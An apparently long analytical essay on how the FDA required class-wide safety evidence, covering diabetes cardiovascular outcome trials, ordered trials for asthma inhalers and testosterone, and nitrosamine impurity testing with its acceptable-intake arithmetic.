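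In EXAMINE, which tested another DPP-4 inhibitor, alogliptin, 106 patients on the drug and 89 on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure. The ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.58, so chance could explain the difference. The result is still compatible with the saxagliptin trial's, because the two estimates are close and EXAMINE was much smaller. Combining the two estimates, weighted by precision, gives a ratio of about 1.25, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.45.

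*Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* reviewed the first five trials to finish and listed a rise in heart-failure admissions only in SAVOR, not in TECOS, the sitagliptin trial. TECOS had nearly as many patients as SAVOR and followed them for longer, so it had a good chance of detecting a rise as large as SAVOR's.

In April 2016 the FDA added heart-failure warnings to the labels of medicines containing saxagliptin and alogliptin, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018). If the FDA had required a statistically significant result for each product, it would have left alogliptin out. If it had labelled the whole class after SAVOR reported in 2013, sitagliptin patients would have received a warning that TECOS did not support two years later. The FDA's choice seems about right to me. It let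 the clear result for saxagliptin strengthen the weak result for alogliptin, but it still wanted some evidence from alogliptin's own trial. Healio was less careful, and by 2018 it was describing the signal as one for "DPP-IV inhibitors" in general.

Benefits also varied within a drug class. Among the GLP-1 drugs, liraglutide and semaglutide reduced cardiovascular events, but lixisenatide and exenatide did not clearly do so, with hazard ratios of 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) and 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00). Doctors who assumed that lixisenatide shared liraglutide's benefit would have promised patients something its own trial had not found. Among the SGLT2 inhibitors, canagliflozin raised the risk of lower-limb amputations, but researchers saw no such increase with empagliflozin. Semaglutide patients also had more complications of diabetic eye disease (50 patients, against 29 in a placebo group of about the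 same size), which nobody had noticed in the earlier trials.

FDA staff could not tell whether these differences came from the drugs, from chance or from the way companies ran the trials. The lixisenatide trial, for example, enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, and it followed them for about a year and a half less than LEADER did. Regulators could learn something about each new drug's effect on heart rhythm from a laboratory test of one potassium channel. But no one knew what caused the heart-failure admissions or the drop in deaths, so only a trial of each drug could show whether it had the same effects.

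### What the trials cost

The Hospitalist's *Diabetes medications and cardiovascular outcome trials* estimates that the patient-years of exposure required for a new diabetes drug rose more than sixtyfold, from 250 to over 15,000. In 2008, a drug company's finance chief estimated that trials cost $30,000 per patient. At that rate, SAVOR would have cost about $500 million, and the trials together, with 190,000 patients in total, nearly $6 billion. These figures are rough, because he was complaining about the rule and a very large trial may cost less per patient.

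Some companies had already finished their trials when the FDA introduced the requirement. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA might refuse Takeda's application for alogliptin, filed months earlier, because it had too little heart data. Takeda eventually met the preapproval limit with early results from EXAMINE, based on 83 events.

The guidance's effect on drug development is clearest in phase 2, where companies first test whether a drug works. Researchers used two commercial databases to compare diabetes drugs with drugs for other digestive and metabolic conditions, before and after the guidance. The rate at which diabetes drugs entered phase 2 fell by 31% relative to the comparison group. But 72% of the diabetes drugs that entered used a new biological mechanism, up from 49%.

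Together, those figures suggest that most of the lost drugs were imitations. Of every 100 diabetes drugs entering phase 2 before the rule, 49 had a new mechanism. A 31% fall would leave 69 drugs, of which 72%, or about 50, would have a new mechanism. The number with familiar mechanisms would drop from 51 to 19. This is approximate, because the 31% fall is measured relative to other drugs and is not a simple count.

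Whether the loss mattered depends on how useful imitative drugs are. A second or third drug of the same type can bring the price down, and the GLP-1 trials show that it can also be better or worse than the first. The researchers found no change in the number of drugs entering phase 1 or phase 3, and no improvement in how well new drugs lowered blood sugar. AJMC reports that an expert group led by William Cefalu of the American Diabetes Association had accepted that the trials added to the cost of drugs but rejected the claim that they discouraged drug development. The phase 2 figures make it hard to accept without qualification that the trials had no such effect.

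### Rosiglitazone after the alarm

Rosiglitazone, the drug behind the 2008 rule, turned out to be less dangerous than the first analysis had suggested. Turner reports that in July 2010 an FDA panel voted 20 to 12 against withdrawing it, but ten of those 20 wanted new warnings and restrictions on its use, and another seven wanted only new warnings. That September the FDA left the drug on sale but limited who could prescribe and dispense it, under a risk-management plan that it required the maker to submit.

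The FDA also asked for a re-examination of RECORD, GlaxoSmithKline's own large trial of the drug's effects on the heart. Mahaffey and colleagues reviewed the cardiovascular events again and published their results in 2013. That November the FDA announced that it was substantially less concerned about heart attacks and lifted the restrictions. It ended the risk programme in December 2015. Turner argues that the agency must have thought from then on that the 2007 analysis had misrepresented the drug. He had testified against that analysis in 2007, so he had a position to defend, but the agency's decisions support him on heart attacks. They do not clear the drug of causing heart failure, which RECORD had already linked to it.

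Researchers settled the question about rosiglitazone by re-examining the records of one existing trial. The class-wide rule did not help because it left out drugs already on sale.

### Luck and neutral results

The FDA wrote the rule to catch drugs that damage the heart, but it caught none. The evidence of harm that had prompted the rule weakened, and the best-known results of the required trials were benefits, which the rule had not required companies to look for. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) notes that several trials found heart and kidney benefits that the researchers had not originally specified as the main outcome. If drug companies had been developing only DPP-4 inhibitors in 2008, the rule would have produced only hazard ratios near 1.00 and one warning about heart failure.

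Steven Nissen, whose analysis of rosiglitazone had led to the rule, disagreed that the discoveries were luck. He told AJMC that advocates of the trials had known "you would learn things you didn't otherwise know". He said this ten years later, when the results were in, but a trial that counts heart attacks and deaths can reveal a benefit as easily as a harm, unlike one that uses a surrogate measure such as the QT interval. No one could have predicted that empagliflozin would succeed, but companies that only had to show that a drug lowered HbA1c could be expected to rarely run trials large enough to find out.

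Neutral results were also useful, at least at first. Saxagliptin's early data had suggested a large benefit that did not exist, and patients and doctors were better off knowing that. Lisa Yanoff, another FDA official responsible for diabetes drugs, said the trials had given "reassuring cardiovascular safety information for millions of diabetes patients" (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

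The diabetes trials are weaker evidence about the next drug than they may seem. FDA staff presented trials of nine drugs to the advisers in 2018, and none of the drugs raised the combined risk. Solving (1 − p)⁹ = 0.05, the equation behind the 3/n rule, gives p ≈ 0.28, so nine clean results cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 28% of similar drugs are harmful. Even this calculation assumes the nine drugs are independent, but they come from only three classes. Companies had probably also dropped some worrying drugs before paying for a large trial.

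Doctors would still have learned something about a drug from another neutral result. But by 2018 the original suspicion had largely gone, and it was hard to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on every drug, including those whose own early trials gave no cause for concern. I think this is a better argument against continuing the rule than the claim that it had succeeded by accident.

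### Ten votes to nine

The FDA put the question to its diabetes advisers on 24 and 25 October 2018. According to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), members agreed that the 2008 guidance had been good for patients and doctors. The agency asked them about each part of the guidance, including the independent panels that judged suspected events, the recruitment of high-risk patients, and the limits of 1.8 and 1.3. It also asked whether findings about one drug should apply to its whole class. Members did not reach a consensus on this, but most said that the mechanisms were unknown and that the FDA should therefore consider each drug separately.

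The committee then voted 10 to 9 that companies should have to rule out an unacceptable rise in cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, "regardless of the presence or absence of a signal" in the drug's own trials. Ten years earlier, the vote for long-term heart data had been 14 to 2.

Kenneth Burman, who voted yes, said there was "no substitution" for a randomised trial. Thomas Wang, a cardiologist at Vanderbilt University, acknowledged that the trials were expensive and did not represent most people with diabetes, but he wanted the FDA to improve them and keep the guidance. On the other side, George Grunberger, a diabetes specialist, objected to requiring a trial when nothing in a drug's record suggested a problem. Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician, wanted more safety data before approval, and not only about the heart. Michael Blaha, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins, thought companies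 would now have to show a heart benefit to compete, whether or not the FDA asked for it.

The close vote overstated the disagreement, since all 19 members wanted changes. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) blamed the close vote on a confusing question, and the minutes record that some members voted no only because of its wording. Many members objected that the trials concentrated on patients who already had heart disease, although more than 70% of people with diabetes do not. They also wanted companies to count heart failure and kidney disease.

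Most members wanted to replace the two limits with something simpler, and many favoured a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. According to Yanoff's slides for the meeting, if 3% of patients had an event each year, excluding a ratio of 1.5 would take 256 events and about 8,500 patient-years, compared with 611 events and about 20,400 patient-years for a ratio of 1.3. A company could have finished the whole test before approval, and nobody would have had to make sure that it completed another trial afterwards. But the FDA would have had to accept a drug that might raise the risk by up to 50%.

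### Patient-years in place of a risk limit

On 9 March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and replaced it with a four-page draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which used neither the old limits nor the single limit. The FDA explained that none of the completed trials had identified a higher risk of heart attacks and similar events, and some had found a lower one. It said its advisers had stressed that it should base trials after approval on signals in the drug's own development, not on "a one-size-fits-all approach". The same advisers had endorsed a requirement for every drug by a one-vote margin, but the FDA followed their discussion more closely than their vote.

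The draft asks for a minimum amount of experience with the drug before approval:

| Patients in the drug's trials | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total exposure in phase 3 | 4,000 patient-years |
| Treated for at least one year | 1,500 |
| Treated for at least two years | 500 |
| With moderate or severe kidney disease | 500 |
| With established cardiovascular disease | 600 |
| Older than 65 | 600 |
| In at least one of the last three groups | 1,200 |

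The draft asks for much more than companies used to provide. The general 1995 guideline expected about 1,500 people to have taken a new long-term drug for any length of time, while the draft asks for 1,500 who have taken it for a year. It also covers the sicker and older patients whom companies had often excluded.

The safety data recommended in the FDA's draft guidance are still far less informative about the heart than the trials they replaced. If a company followed an equally large comparison group and 1 to 2% of all patients had a cardiovascular event each year, its trials would produce 80 to 160 events. With 80 events, the company could reliably rule out only about a doubling of the risk, and with 160, an increase of about two-thirds. The old final limit was an increase of 30%. The FDA still recommends in the draft that companies rigorously collect and adjudicate cardiovascular events,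 and it can ask for a minimum number of events if a particular drug raises concern. But a small harm with no early warning could now go unnoticed until after approval, as it could before 2008.

Drug companies also objected to the new numbers. According to Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, their comments called the 4,000 patient-years too prescriptive, unnecessarily large and poorly justified.

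The FDA withdrew its final guidance on heart safety and has apparently not finalized the draft that replaced it. In May 2026, more than six years later, the FDA's website still marked the draft "not for implementation". This probably matters less than it sounds, because companies seeking approval almost always follow drafts too. The basis for approval has not changed. RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that a separate FDA draft on diabetes drugs kept the change in HbA1c after six months as the main measure of whether most of these drugs work.

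Companies still run large heart trials when they want to advertise a benefit. The FDA approved oral semaglutide for blood sugar in 2019. In October 2025, after a trial of nearly 10,000 patients, it also approved the tablets for reducing heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in high-risk adults with type 2 diabetes, NEJM Clinician reported.

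## Trials ordered from makers of drugs already on sale: asthma inhalers and testosterone

Congress gave the FDA the power, starting in March 2008, to order trials of drugs already on sale, but the FDA left those drugs out of its diabetes rule that year. It later used the power on two whole groups of products. In 2011 it ordered the makers of certain asthma inhalers to run separate trials with nearly the same design. In 2015 it ordered the makers of testosterone products to find out whether testosterone causes heart attacks and strokes, and several of them paid for one trial together.

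### Deaths among patients using salmeterol

In asthma, the airways become inflamed and the muscles around them tighten. Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs), such as salmeterol and formoterol, relax the muscles, and inhaled steroids reduce the inflammation. A patient who breathes easily on a LABA may stop taking the steroid, and the next attack can then be severe. The review *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists* lists this among the concerns that arose after LABAs arrived in the 1990s. It also describes a British study of more than 25,000 people, in which asthma deaths were three times as common with salmeterol as with salbutamol, a related drug, but there were so few deaths that the difference could have been due to chance.

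A larger signal came from the Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial (SMART), which compared salmeterol with placebo after the drug was on sale. *Asthma in Sickle Cell Disease* reports that over six months, patients on salmeterol had twice as many deaths from respiratory causes as those on placebo, and more than four times as many from asthma. Most of the increase was among African American patients, who had seven times as many asthma deaths on salmeterol. NEJM Clinician reported that a pooled analysis of 19 placebo-controlled trials, with 33,826 participants, then found an odds ratio of 3.5 for asthma deaths on any long-acting beta-agonist (LABA). This amounted to about one extra death per 1,000 patients.

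But SMART had neither required patients to take an inhaled steroid nor checked whether they did. When FDA staff pooled the trials for a meeting of advisers in December 2008, they saw no increase in serious asthma events among patients assigned a steroid as well, but too few patients had taken both drugs for the FDA to rely on this result. They also saw a larger excess of serious events in children than in adults.

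The FDA had already added boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The first came in 2003, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. It covered salmeterol, and the FDA later extended it to every LABA. But doctors couldn't learn from a warning whether adding a steroid removed the danger, and most of these products contained both a LABA and a steroid.

### Why the FDA could give an order

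The makers of these inhalers already had FDA approval, so guidance would have had little influence on them. The FDA instead used section 505(o)(3) to order trials. That section allows the FDA to rely on evidence from related drugs, so the findings about salmeterol could support an order to a company that sold formoterol.

In both cases, the FDA's advisers helped it show that a less demanding study would not be enough. In 2010, a committee voted that randomised trials would be the best way to assess serious asthma events in patients who added a LABA to a steroid, according to BioCentury's *FDA requiring LABA safety trials* (2011). In 2014, another group of advisers generally agreed that only a prospective, well-controlled trial could show whether testosterone harms the heart, a conclusion very close to the finding the law requires.

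### Four trials to one design

In its April notice, FDA (2011) set out five trials. Four would each test one company's product in 11,700 patients aged 12 or over, 46,800 in all. The products were GlaxoSmithKline's Advair Diskus, AstraZeneca's Symbicort, Merck's Dulera and Novartis's Foradil. For six months, half the patients would take the LABA with an inhaled steroid and half would take the steroid alone. The first three products combined both drugs in one inhaler. Foradil contained only the LABA, formoterol, so patients taking it would get the steroid from a second inhaler. In the fifth trial, 6,200 children aged 4 to 11 would take Advair Diskus or its steroid alone.

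Each company had to test its own product, but the FDA also wanted to combine the results to study rare events such as deaths, according to *Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)*, a set of slides by Lim, an FDA physician. The companies therefore shared three committees. One oversaw all the trials, another monitored patients' safety, and a third decided, without knowing which treatment the patient had taken, whether each death or hospital admission was due to asthma. *Adding LABAs to ICSs do not increase serious asthma events* notes that the combined analysis was planned before the trials were designed, so nobody could choose the method to suit the results.

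Each trial counted patients who died of asthma, needed a breathing tube because of it, or went into hospital with it. To pass, a company had to rule out a doubling of the risk, a non-inferiority margin of 2.0. The formula from the diabetes trials gives the number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing if the drug is harmless:

d ≈ 42 / (ln 2)² ≈ 87

If about 0.75% of patients had an event in six months, a trial would need about 11,600 patients to reach 87 events, which is close to the size the FDA set. Using the diabetes limit of 1.3 would have required 611 events, or more than 80,000 patients in each trial. The FDA kept the trials smaller by accepting a looser test. With 87 events, a product that raised the risk of serious events by half would still pass about one time in four.

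### What the asthma trials found

All the completed trials met their limits. FDA (2017) published the results along with its own pooled analysis:

| Product tested | Patients | Events with LABA and steroid | Events with steroid alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advair Diskus | 11,679 | 34 | 33 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) | 2.0 |
| Symbicort | 11,693 | 43 | 40 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.65) | 2.0 |
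| Dulera | 11,729 | 39 | 32 | 1.22 (0.76 to 1.94) | 2.0 |
| Three adult trials pooled | about 35,100 | 116 | 105 | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) | none |
| Advair Diskus, children | 6,208 | 27 | 21 | 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27) | 2.7 |

None of the adult trials reached 87 events, because fewer patients than expected had serious attacks. Dulera passed narrowly. If one of the 32 patients who had an event on the steroid alone had been in the other group, the upper end of the interval would have been about 2.06, and Dulera would have failed. The pooled result is much more reassuring because it rules out an increase in risk of more than 44%.

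The shared committee's own analysis, *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting beta2-Agonists* (Busse, Bateman and colleagues, 2018), covered 36,010 patients, including the 823 whom Novartis had enrolled before it stopped its trial. Serious asthma events occurred in 119 of 18,004 patients on both drugs and 108 of 18,006 on the steroid alone. The relative risk was 1.09 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.43), almost the same as the FDA's hazard ratio. Patients on both drugs had fewer ordinary flare-ups (9.8% against 11.7%), so the safety trials also gave doctors a reason to prescribe the combination.

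The committee's main outcome, deaths and intubations, gave it very little information because only four patients had either. Two died, both on the combination, and there were three intubations, two of them on the steroid alone. The FDA's earlier pooled data had suggested a death rate of 0.06% over six months, or about 20 deaths in a group this size. At the rate the committee observed, a trial would need nearly 800,000 patients to rule out a doubling of deaths and intubations. Busse and colleagues concluded that prospective studies were unlikely ever to measure this risk precisely. In practice, hospital admissions had become a surrogate for deaths. This is reasonable because a severe attack usually comes before an asthma death, but a drug could in principle make a few attacks deadlier without sending more people to hospital.

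The trials were also least informative about the patients of most concern. Earlier data had shown the largest excess risk in children, but the children's trial had the loosest limit on acceptable risk, and its result is compatible with slightly more than a doubling of the risk. Among the 3,419 Black patients in the combined analysis, the relative risk was 1.08, but with a wide confidence interval of 0.58 to 2.01. The trials excluded people who had already had a life-threatening asthma attack.

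In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning about asthma deaths from inhalers that combine a LABA with a steroid, and kept it on those that contain only a LABA. The FDA had started by treating all drugs containing a LABA as one class, and ended with two classes based on whether patients take the LABA with a steroid. The decision also covered Breo Ellipta, a combination containing vilanterol, a LABA that none of the trials had tested. With the diabetes drugs, the FDA had waited for some evidence from alogliptin's own trial before adding a heart-failure warning. Here it removed Breo's warning based on other companies' results. That is defensible if the danger comes from taking a LABA without a steroid, because patients can't skip the steroid when both drugs are in the same inhaler.

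### Testosterone studies that disagreed

Doctors prescribe testosterone for hypogonadism, in which the body makes too little of it. The FDA approved it only for cases caused by a disorder of the testicles, pituitary gland or brain, but doctors also gave it to many men whose levels had fallen with age. The number of American men with a prescription rose from 1.3 million in 2009 to 2.3 million in 2013. In one insurance database, about a fifth of those treated had no claim for a blood test of their testosterone level.

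The FDA began to review the drug's effect on the heart in 2010, after researchers stopped a small trial early because more men on testosterone were having cardiovascular events. By March 2015 it had five observational studies and two pooled analyses of trials, and FDA (2015) summarised them:

| Study | Men studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigen | Veterans who had had heart imaging | More heart attacks, strokes and deaths with testosterone (1.29, 1.04 to 1.58) |
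| Finkle | Men in an insurance database | More heart attacks in the 90 days after a first prescription (1.36, 1.03 to 1.81) |
| Shores | Veterans over 40 | Fewer deaths with testosterone (0.61, 0.42 to 0.88) |
| Muraleedharan | British men with type 2 diabetes | More deaths without testosterone (2.30, 1.30 to 3.90) |
| Baillargeon | Medicare patients over 65 | No clear difference in heart attacks (0.84, 0.69 to 1.02) |
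| Xu | 27 pooled trials | More cardiovascular events with testosterone (1.5, 1.1 to 2.1) |
| Corona | 26 pooled trials | No significant increase in major events |

In the first five studies, doctors and patients had decided who took testosterone. Healthier men might have been more likely to ask for it, or sicker men more likely to receive it, and either could produce a difference that the hormone had not caused. The two pooled analyses used randomised trials and had 20 trials in common, but they disagreed. Xu and colleagues counted 180 cardiovascular events of all kinds, while Corona and colleagues counted 51 major ones. Even if those 51 events had been split evenly between the testosterone and control groups, the analysis could not have ruled out an increase in risk of about 70%. Neither analysis could settle whether testosterone raised cardiovascular risk, and the FDA criticised the methods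 of both.

The advisers who met in September 2014 considered the signal of cardiovascular risk weak. In March 2015 the FDA ordered all testosterone manufacturers to warn of a possible increase in heart attacks and strokes, state the approved uses more clearly, and conduct a trial. It encouraged them to run one together but allowed separate trials.

This document was a safety notice announcing a compulsory trial, though the scientific paper on that trial describes it as "a guidance" that "required" manufacturers to act.

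### One trial for every testosterone product

A group of manufacturers led by AbbVie and including Acerus, Endo and Upsher-Smith paid for the trial, called TRAVERSE. The Cleveland Clinic ran it. Michael Lincoff, its first author, had served on the advisory committee that recommended it, according to Cleveland Clinic's *TRAVERSE study supports cardiovascular safety of testosterone therapy when used as indicated*. Its senior author was Steven Nissen, whose analysis of rosiglitazone had led to the diabetes rule.

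*Cardiovascular Safety of Testosterone-Replacement Therapy* (Lincoff, Bhasin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Researchers at 316 American sites enrolled men aged 45 to 80 who had symptoms of hypogonadism, two low testosterone readings, and either heart disease or a high risk of it. Half used a testosterone gel each day and half used a placebo. A central computer system adjusted the testosterone doses and made sham adjustments for the placebo group, so that nobody could guess who was taking testosterone. The final count was 5,204 men, after researchers removed 42 records belonging to 20 men who had enrolled more than once.

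The limit was a hazard ratio of 1.5, for which the formula gives 256 events. The researchers expected 1.5% of the men to have an event each year, but a check in April 2019 showed a lower rate. They then stopped enrolling men who had only risk factors and enrolled only those with existing heart disease, who would have events sooner.

Over an average of 33 months, 182 of 2,596 men on testosterone (7.0%) had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 190 of 2,602 on placebo (7.3%). The hazard ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.17). The trial recorded more of these events (372) than all earlier randomised trials of testosterone combined.

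The main weakness is that about 61% of the men in each group stopped using their gel, and the average treatment lasted only 22 months. This favours the company in a trial meant to detect harm, because a man who has stopped taking a drug is less likely to be hurt by it. To allow for this, the researchers planned to continue until 256 events had occurred within a year of a man's last dose, and they ended with 306. Counting only those events, the hazard ratio was 1.02 (0.81 to 1.27), still well below the limit. They could not make a similar correction for the men who left the trial altogether. About a fifth withdrew before the final visits began, and Lincoff and colleagues could not rule out some bias from this.

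TRAVERSE also found problems outside its main outcome, as saxagliptin's trial had. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, occurred in 91 men on testosterone and 63 on placebo. The testosterone group had 24 blood clots in the lungs and 60 cases of sudden kidney injury, compared with 12 and 40 in the placebo group. The researchers had not expected the kidney injuries or the irregular heartbeats. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the trial compared so many outcomes.

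### The new labels of 2025

On 28 February 2025 the FDA recommended that manufacturers add the TRAVERSE results to the labels of all testosterone products and remove the language about heart risk from the boxed warning (FDA, 2025). It kept the statement limiting use in men whose testosterone has fallen with age, and it required a warning about raised blood pressure on products that lacked one. MedShadow's *Testosterone Drugs and High Blood Pressure Risk* dates the update of AndroGel, a leading gel, to 11 July 2025.

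The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills criticised the FDA for relying on a single industry-funded trial and ignoring the evidence behind the original warning. The second criticism seems weak to me. The earlier evidence was mixed, which is why the FDA ordered the trial. The first is stronger, because nobody has repeated TRAVERSE and most of its participants stopped treatment. Lincoff himself said that the results should not justify treating men unlike those in the trial, as Healio (2023) reported. Such men include those prescribed testosterone without a blood test, who were part of the reason for the FDA's concern.

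### Matched trials or a shared trial

| | Asthma inhalers (adults) | Testosterone |
|---|---|---|
| FDA order | April 2011 | March 2015 |
| Completed trials | Three, matched | One, shared |
| Patients | About 35,100 | 5,204 |
| Patient-years observed | About 17,500 | About 14,300 |
| Events counted | 221 | 372 |
| Largest increase still compatible with the results | 44% | 17% |
| FDA's label decision | December 2017 | February 2025 |

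The asthma trials enrolled far more patients than the testosterone trial but followed them for only six months, so the two efforts were similar in patient-years. Separate trials need more patients in total because each company repeats the same test. If four testosterone companies had each run a trial to rule out the same increase in risk, they would have needed 1,024 events and more than 20,000 men in total. The asthma companies could have ruled out a doubling of the risk with one shared trial of 11,700 patients, if the FDA had been willing to apply one product's result to the others. By enrolling more patients, they got a separate result for each product and a more precise one for the class.

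The matched asthma trials were faster than TRAVERSE. The FDA had the first asthma results in January 2016, less than five years after its order, and the last in September 2017, three months after the deadline. TRAVERSE enrolled its first patient in May 2018, more than three years after the FDA ordered a testosterone trial, and the FDA changed the labels almost ten years after that order. The testosterone companies had to agree on one protocol and one budget, which may have caused some of the delay, but the asthma companies also had to agree on a common design. The larger reason is probably that TRAVERSE had to follow a few thousand men for years to record enough events, while the asthma trials followed many more people for a short time.

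A shared trial of one testosterone gel can't reveal differences between products. The matched asthma trials could have, but they had too few events. Their hazard ratios of 1.03, 1.07 and 1.22 have confidence intervals too wide to show whether Dulera is riskier than Advair. Each company also compared its product with a different steroid. The common design mattered mainly because it let the committee combine the trials and because three independent trials with similar results are more convincing than one.

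Novartis's departure shows the main risk of separate trials. The company withdrew Foradil from the American market and ended its trial in October 2015, for reasons other than safety, after enrolling 823 of the planned 11,700 patients. Three patients in each group had had a serious event. The FDA still learned about formoterol because two other companies were testing it. But only Novartis's trial had patients take the steroid from a separate inhaler, which they could easily neglect, so no completed trial could test whether neglecting the steroid had caused the deaths in SMART, as was suspected. A shared trial could have continued, though the remaining companies would have had to cover Novartis's share of the costs.

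Sharing a trial also lets some companies benefit without paying for it. The FDA's recommendation on heart risk applied to every testosterone product, whoever had funded TRAVERSE. Separate orders prevent this only if they cover every product, and the asthma orders did not cover Breo, which came on the market in 2013.

The choice between one trial and several also depends on how similar the drugs are. The asthma companies sold different LABAs with different steroids, so one product's result might not apply to another. Every testosterone product delivers the same hormone, which makes a single trial easier to justify, although a gel, an injection and a pill may raise its level in the blood differently. Studies of an injection and a pill before approval had both shown a rise in blood pressure, and in March 2018 the FDA ordered a separate blood pressure study of every testosterone product, using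 monitors that patients wear as they go about their day. Separate studies were practical because researchers could measure blood pressure quickly, without waiting for heart attacks to occur. The completed studies confirmed a rise across the class, and the FDA asked for each product's own figures on its label.

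## Nitrosamine impurities: from one blood-pressure drug to tests across the industry

The power the FDA used on asthma inhalers and testosterone does not cover generic drugs, and the trials it required took years. When a probable carcinogen turned up in 2018 in generic tablets that people took every day, the agency instead relied on the law about how companies make drugs.

The carcinogen was N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). It belongs to the nitrosamines, compounds that form when nitrites react with amines, which are common in drug chemistry. Cured meat and drinking water can contain small amounts. NDMA causes cancer in animals, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as probably carcinogenic to humans.

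### From one ingredient maker to every chemically made drug

European regulators found nitrosamine contamination in the active ingredient of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, according to The Independent's *How to know if your blood pressure medicine is included*. A Chinese company had sold the ingredient to several makers of valsartan tablets, so many companies had to recall their products. The FDA heard of the problem in June 2018 and then found unacceptable levels of nitrosamines in several related blood-pressure drugs from different firms, according to the timeline in its current guidance, *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024). The recalls left some of these drugs in short supply.

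Until then, the affected drugs had been closely related. But when FDA scientists studied how companies make drugs, they learned that common chemical reactions could produce other nitrosamines too. Because the problem came from manufacturing, any drug made with similar reactions or materials could have it.

In September 2019 the FDA learned of NDMA in two heartburn drugs, ranitidine (Zantac) and nizatidine. NDMA could build up in some ranitidine products stored at room temperature, so a tablet that was clean when it left the factory might not stay clean. In April 2020 the FDA asked companies to take all ranitidine off the American market. After reports from abroad, the FDA also tested samples of metformin, a diabetes drug, and by February 2020 had found some NDMA, but none above its limit. In May it found certain lots of the extended-release tablets over the limit and asked their makers to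 recall those lots. Although both drugs contained NDMA, only testing could show that ranitidine needed a complete withdrawal and metformin a few recalls.

| Date | Products under suspicion | What prompted the concern |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Valsartan, then related blood-pressure drugs | NDMA in one company's ingredient |
| 2019 to 2020 | Ranitidine, nizatidine, metformin | NDMA in drugs for other illnesses |
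| September 2020 | All drugs with chemically made ingredients | Common reactions and materials that can produce nitrosamines |
| 2021 to 2023 | The same drugs, for nitrosamines formed from the drug itself | Varenicline, for giving up smoking, then sitagliptin, for diabetes |
| August 2025 | Drugs in infusion bags | Signs that nitrosamines leach from the bags |

The FDA did not expect nitrosamines in most ingredients, but it had two reasons to ask every maker to look for them. Routine purity tests were unlikely to detect them, so a company that had never found a nitrosamine might not have run a test able to detect it. Nitrosamines could also appear in some batches but not in others that the same company made by the same process.

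The fourth row of the table covers a different chemical problem. Traces of nitrite in a tablet's inactive ingredients can react with the drug itself, and the resulting impurity is usually unique to that drug. By September 2024 the FDA's website listed limits for 270 of these and similar impurities, according to RAPS's *FDA revises final guidance on nitrosamine impurities*. Most of the entries are hypothetical, meaning that FDA staff worked out from a drug's structure which nitrosamine it could form, whether or not anyone had found it. The last row covers packaging. In August 2025 the FDA posted a notice that a nitrosamine called NDBA might be leaching into drugs from infusion bags, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Notes the Emergence of a New Nitrosamine Impurity Issue* (2025).

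### Three steps for every maker

The FDA issued its guidance in September 2020 and revised it in February 2021 and September 2024. As with the diabetes rule of 2008, it skipped the usual comment period, because it thought manufacturers needed the information quickly. The guidance asks each company to take three steps:

1. Assess the risk that nitrosamines could form in each product, from raw materials to the end of its shelf life. The company keeps this assessment on file and shows it to the FDA on request.
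2. If there is any risk, test at least three representative batches, including some near their expiry date, with a method sensitive enough to find nitrosamines.
3. Make any changes needed to prevent or reduce the impurity, and report them to the FDA.

The test result determines how much the company has to do:

| Nitrosamine found | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% of the limit | No routine testing, if it understands the cause and controls the process |
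| Between 10% and 100% of the limit | Test batches on release and during storage, and notify the FDA 30 days before selling drugs made under the new controls |
| Above the limit | Hold back the batch, change the recipe, process or packaging, and get FDA approval for any major change |

A company can skip the second step if it tries to force the reaction in the laboratory and no nitrosamine forms.

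The European Medicines Agency (EMA) made a parallel request, also in steps. The agencies shared test methods, and the FDA took the 10% threshold from its European and Canadian counterparts. In Europe, companies send their test results to the regulators on a standard form, while the FDA lets them keep their risk assessments on file. Europe also set deadlines for ingredient makers. Pink Sheet's *Europe Stands Firm On Nitrosamine Assessment Deadline For APIs* reported that the European body responsible for drug-quality standards refused further general extensions but advised companies that had missed the deadline to propose a new date with reasons.

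### How 96 nanograms became 0.3 parts per million

The limit for each nitrosamine is an "acceptable intake", the daily amount that would give about one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people who took it every day for 70 years. For NDMA, the FDA started with rats. A daily dose of 0.0959 mg per kilogram of body weight gave tumours to half of them, a risk of 1 in 2. Assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose, one 50,000th of that dose carries a risk of 1 in 100,000. For a person weighing 50 kg:

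acceptable intake = 0.0959 mg × 50 / 50,000 = 0.0000959 mg, or about 96 nanograms (ng) a day

A company then has to convert this into a concentration in its own tablets. One nanogram per milligram is one part per million (ppm), so the company divides the intake by the highest daily dose in milligrams. For valsartan, with a highest dose of 320 mg:

96 ng / 320 mg = 0.3 ppm

A drug that people take at 2,000 mg a day could contain only 0.048 ppm, while one taken at 200 mg a day could contain 0.48 ppm. Each company therefore has its own concentration limit, but patients on any of these drugs face the same maximum risk.

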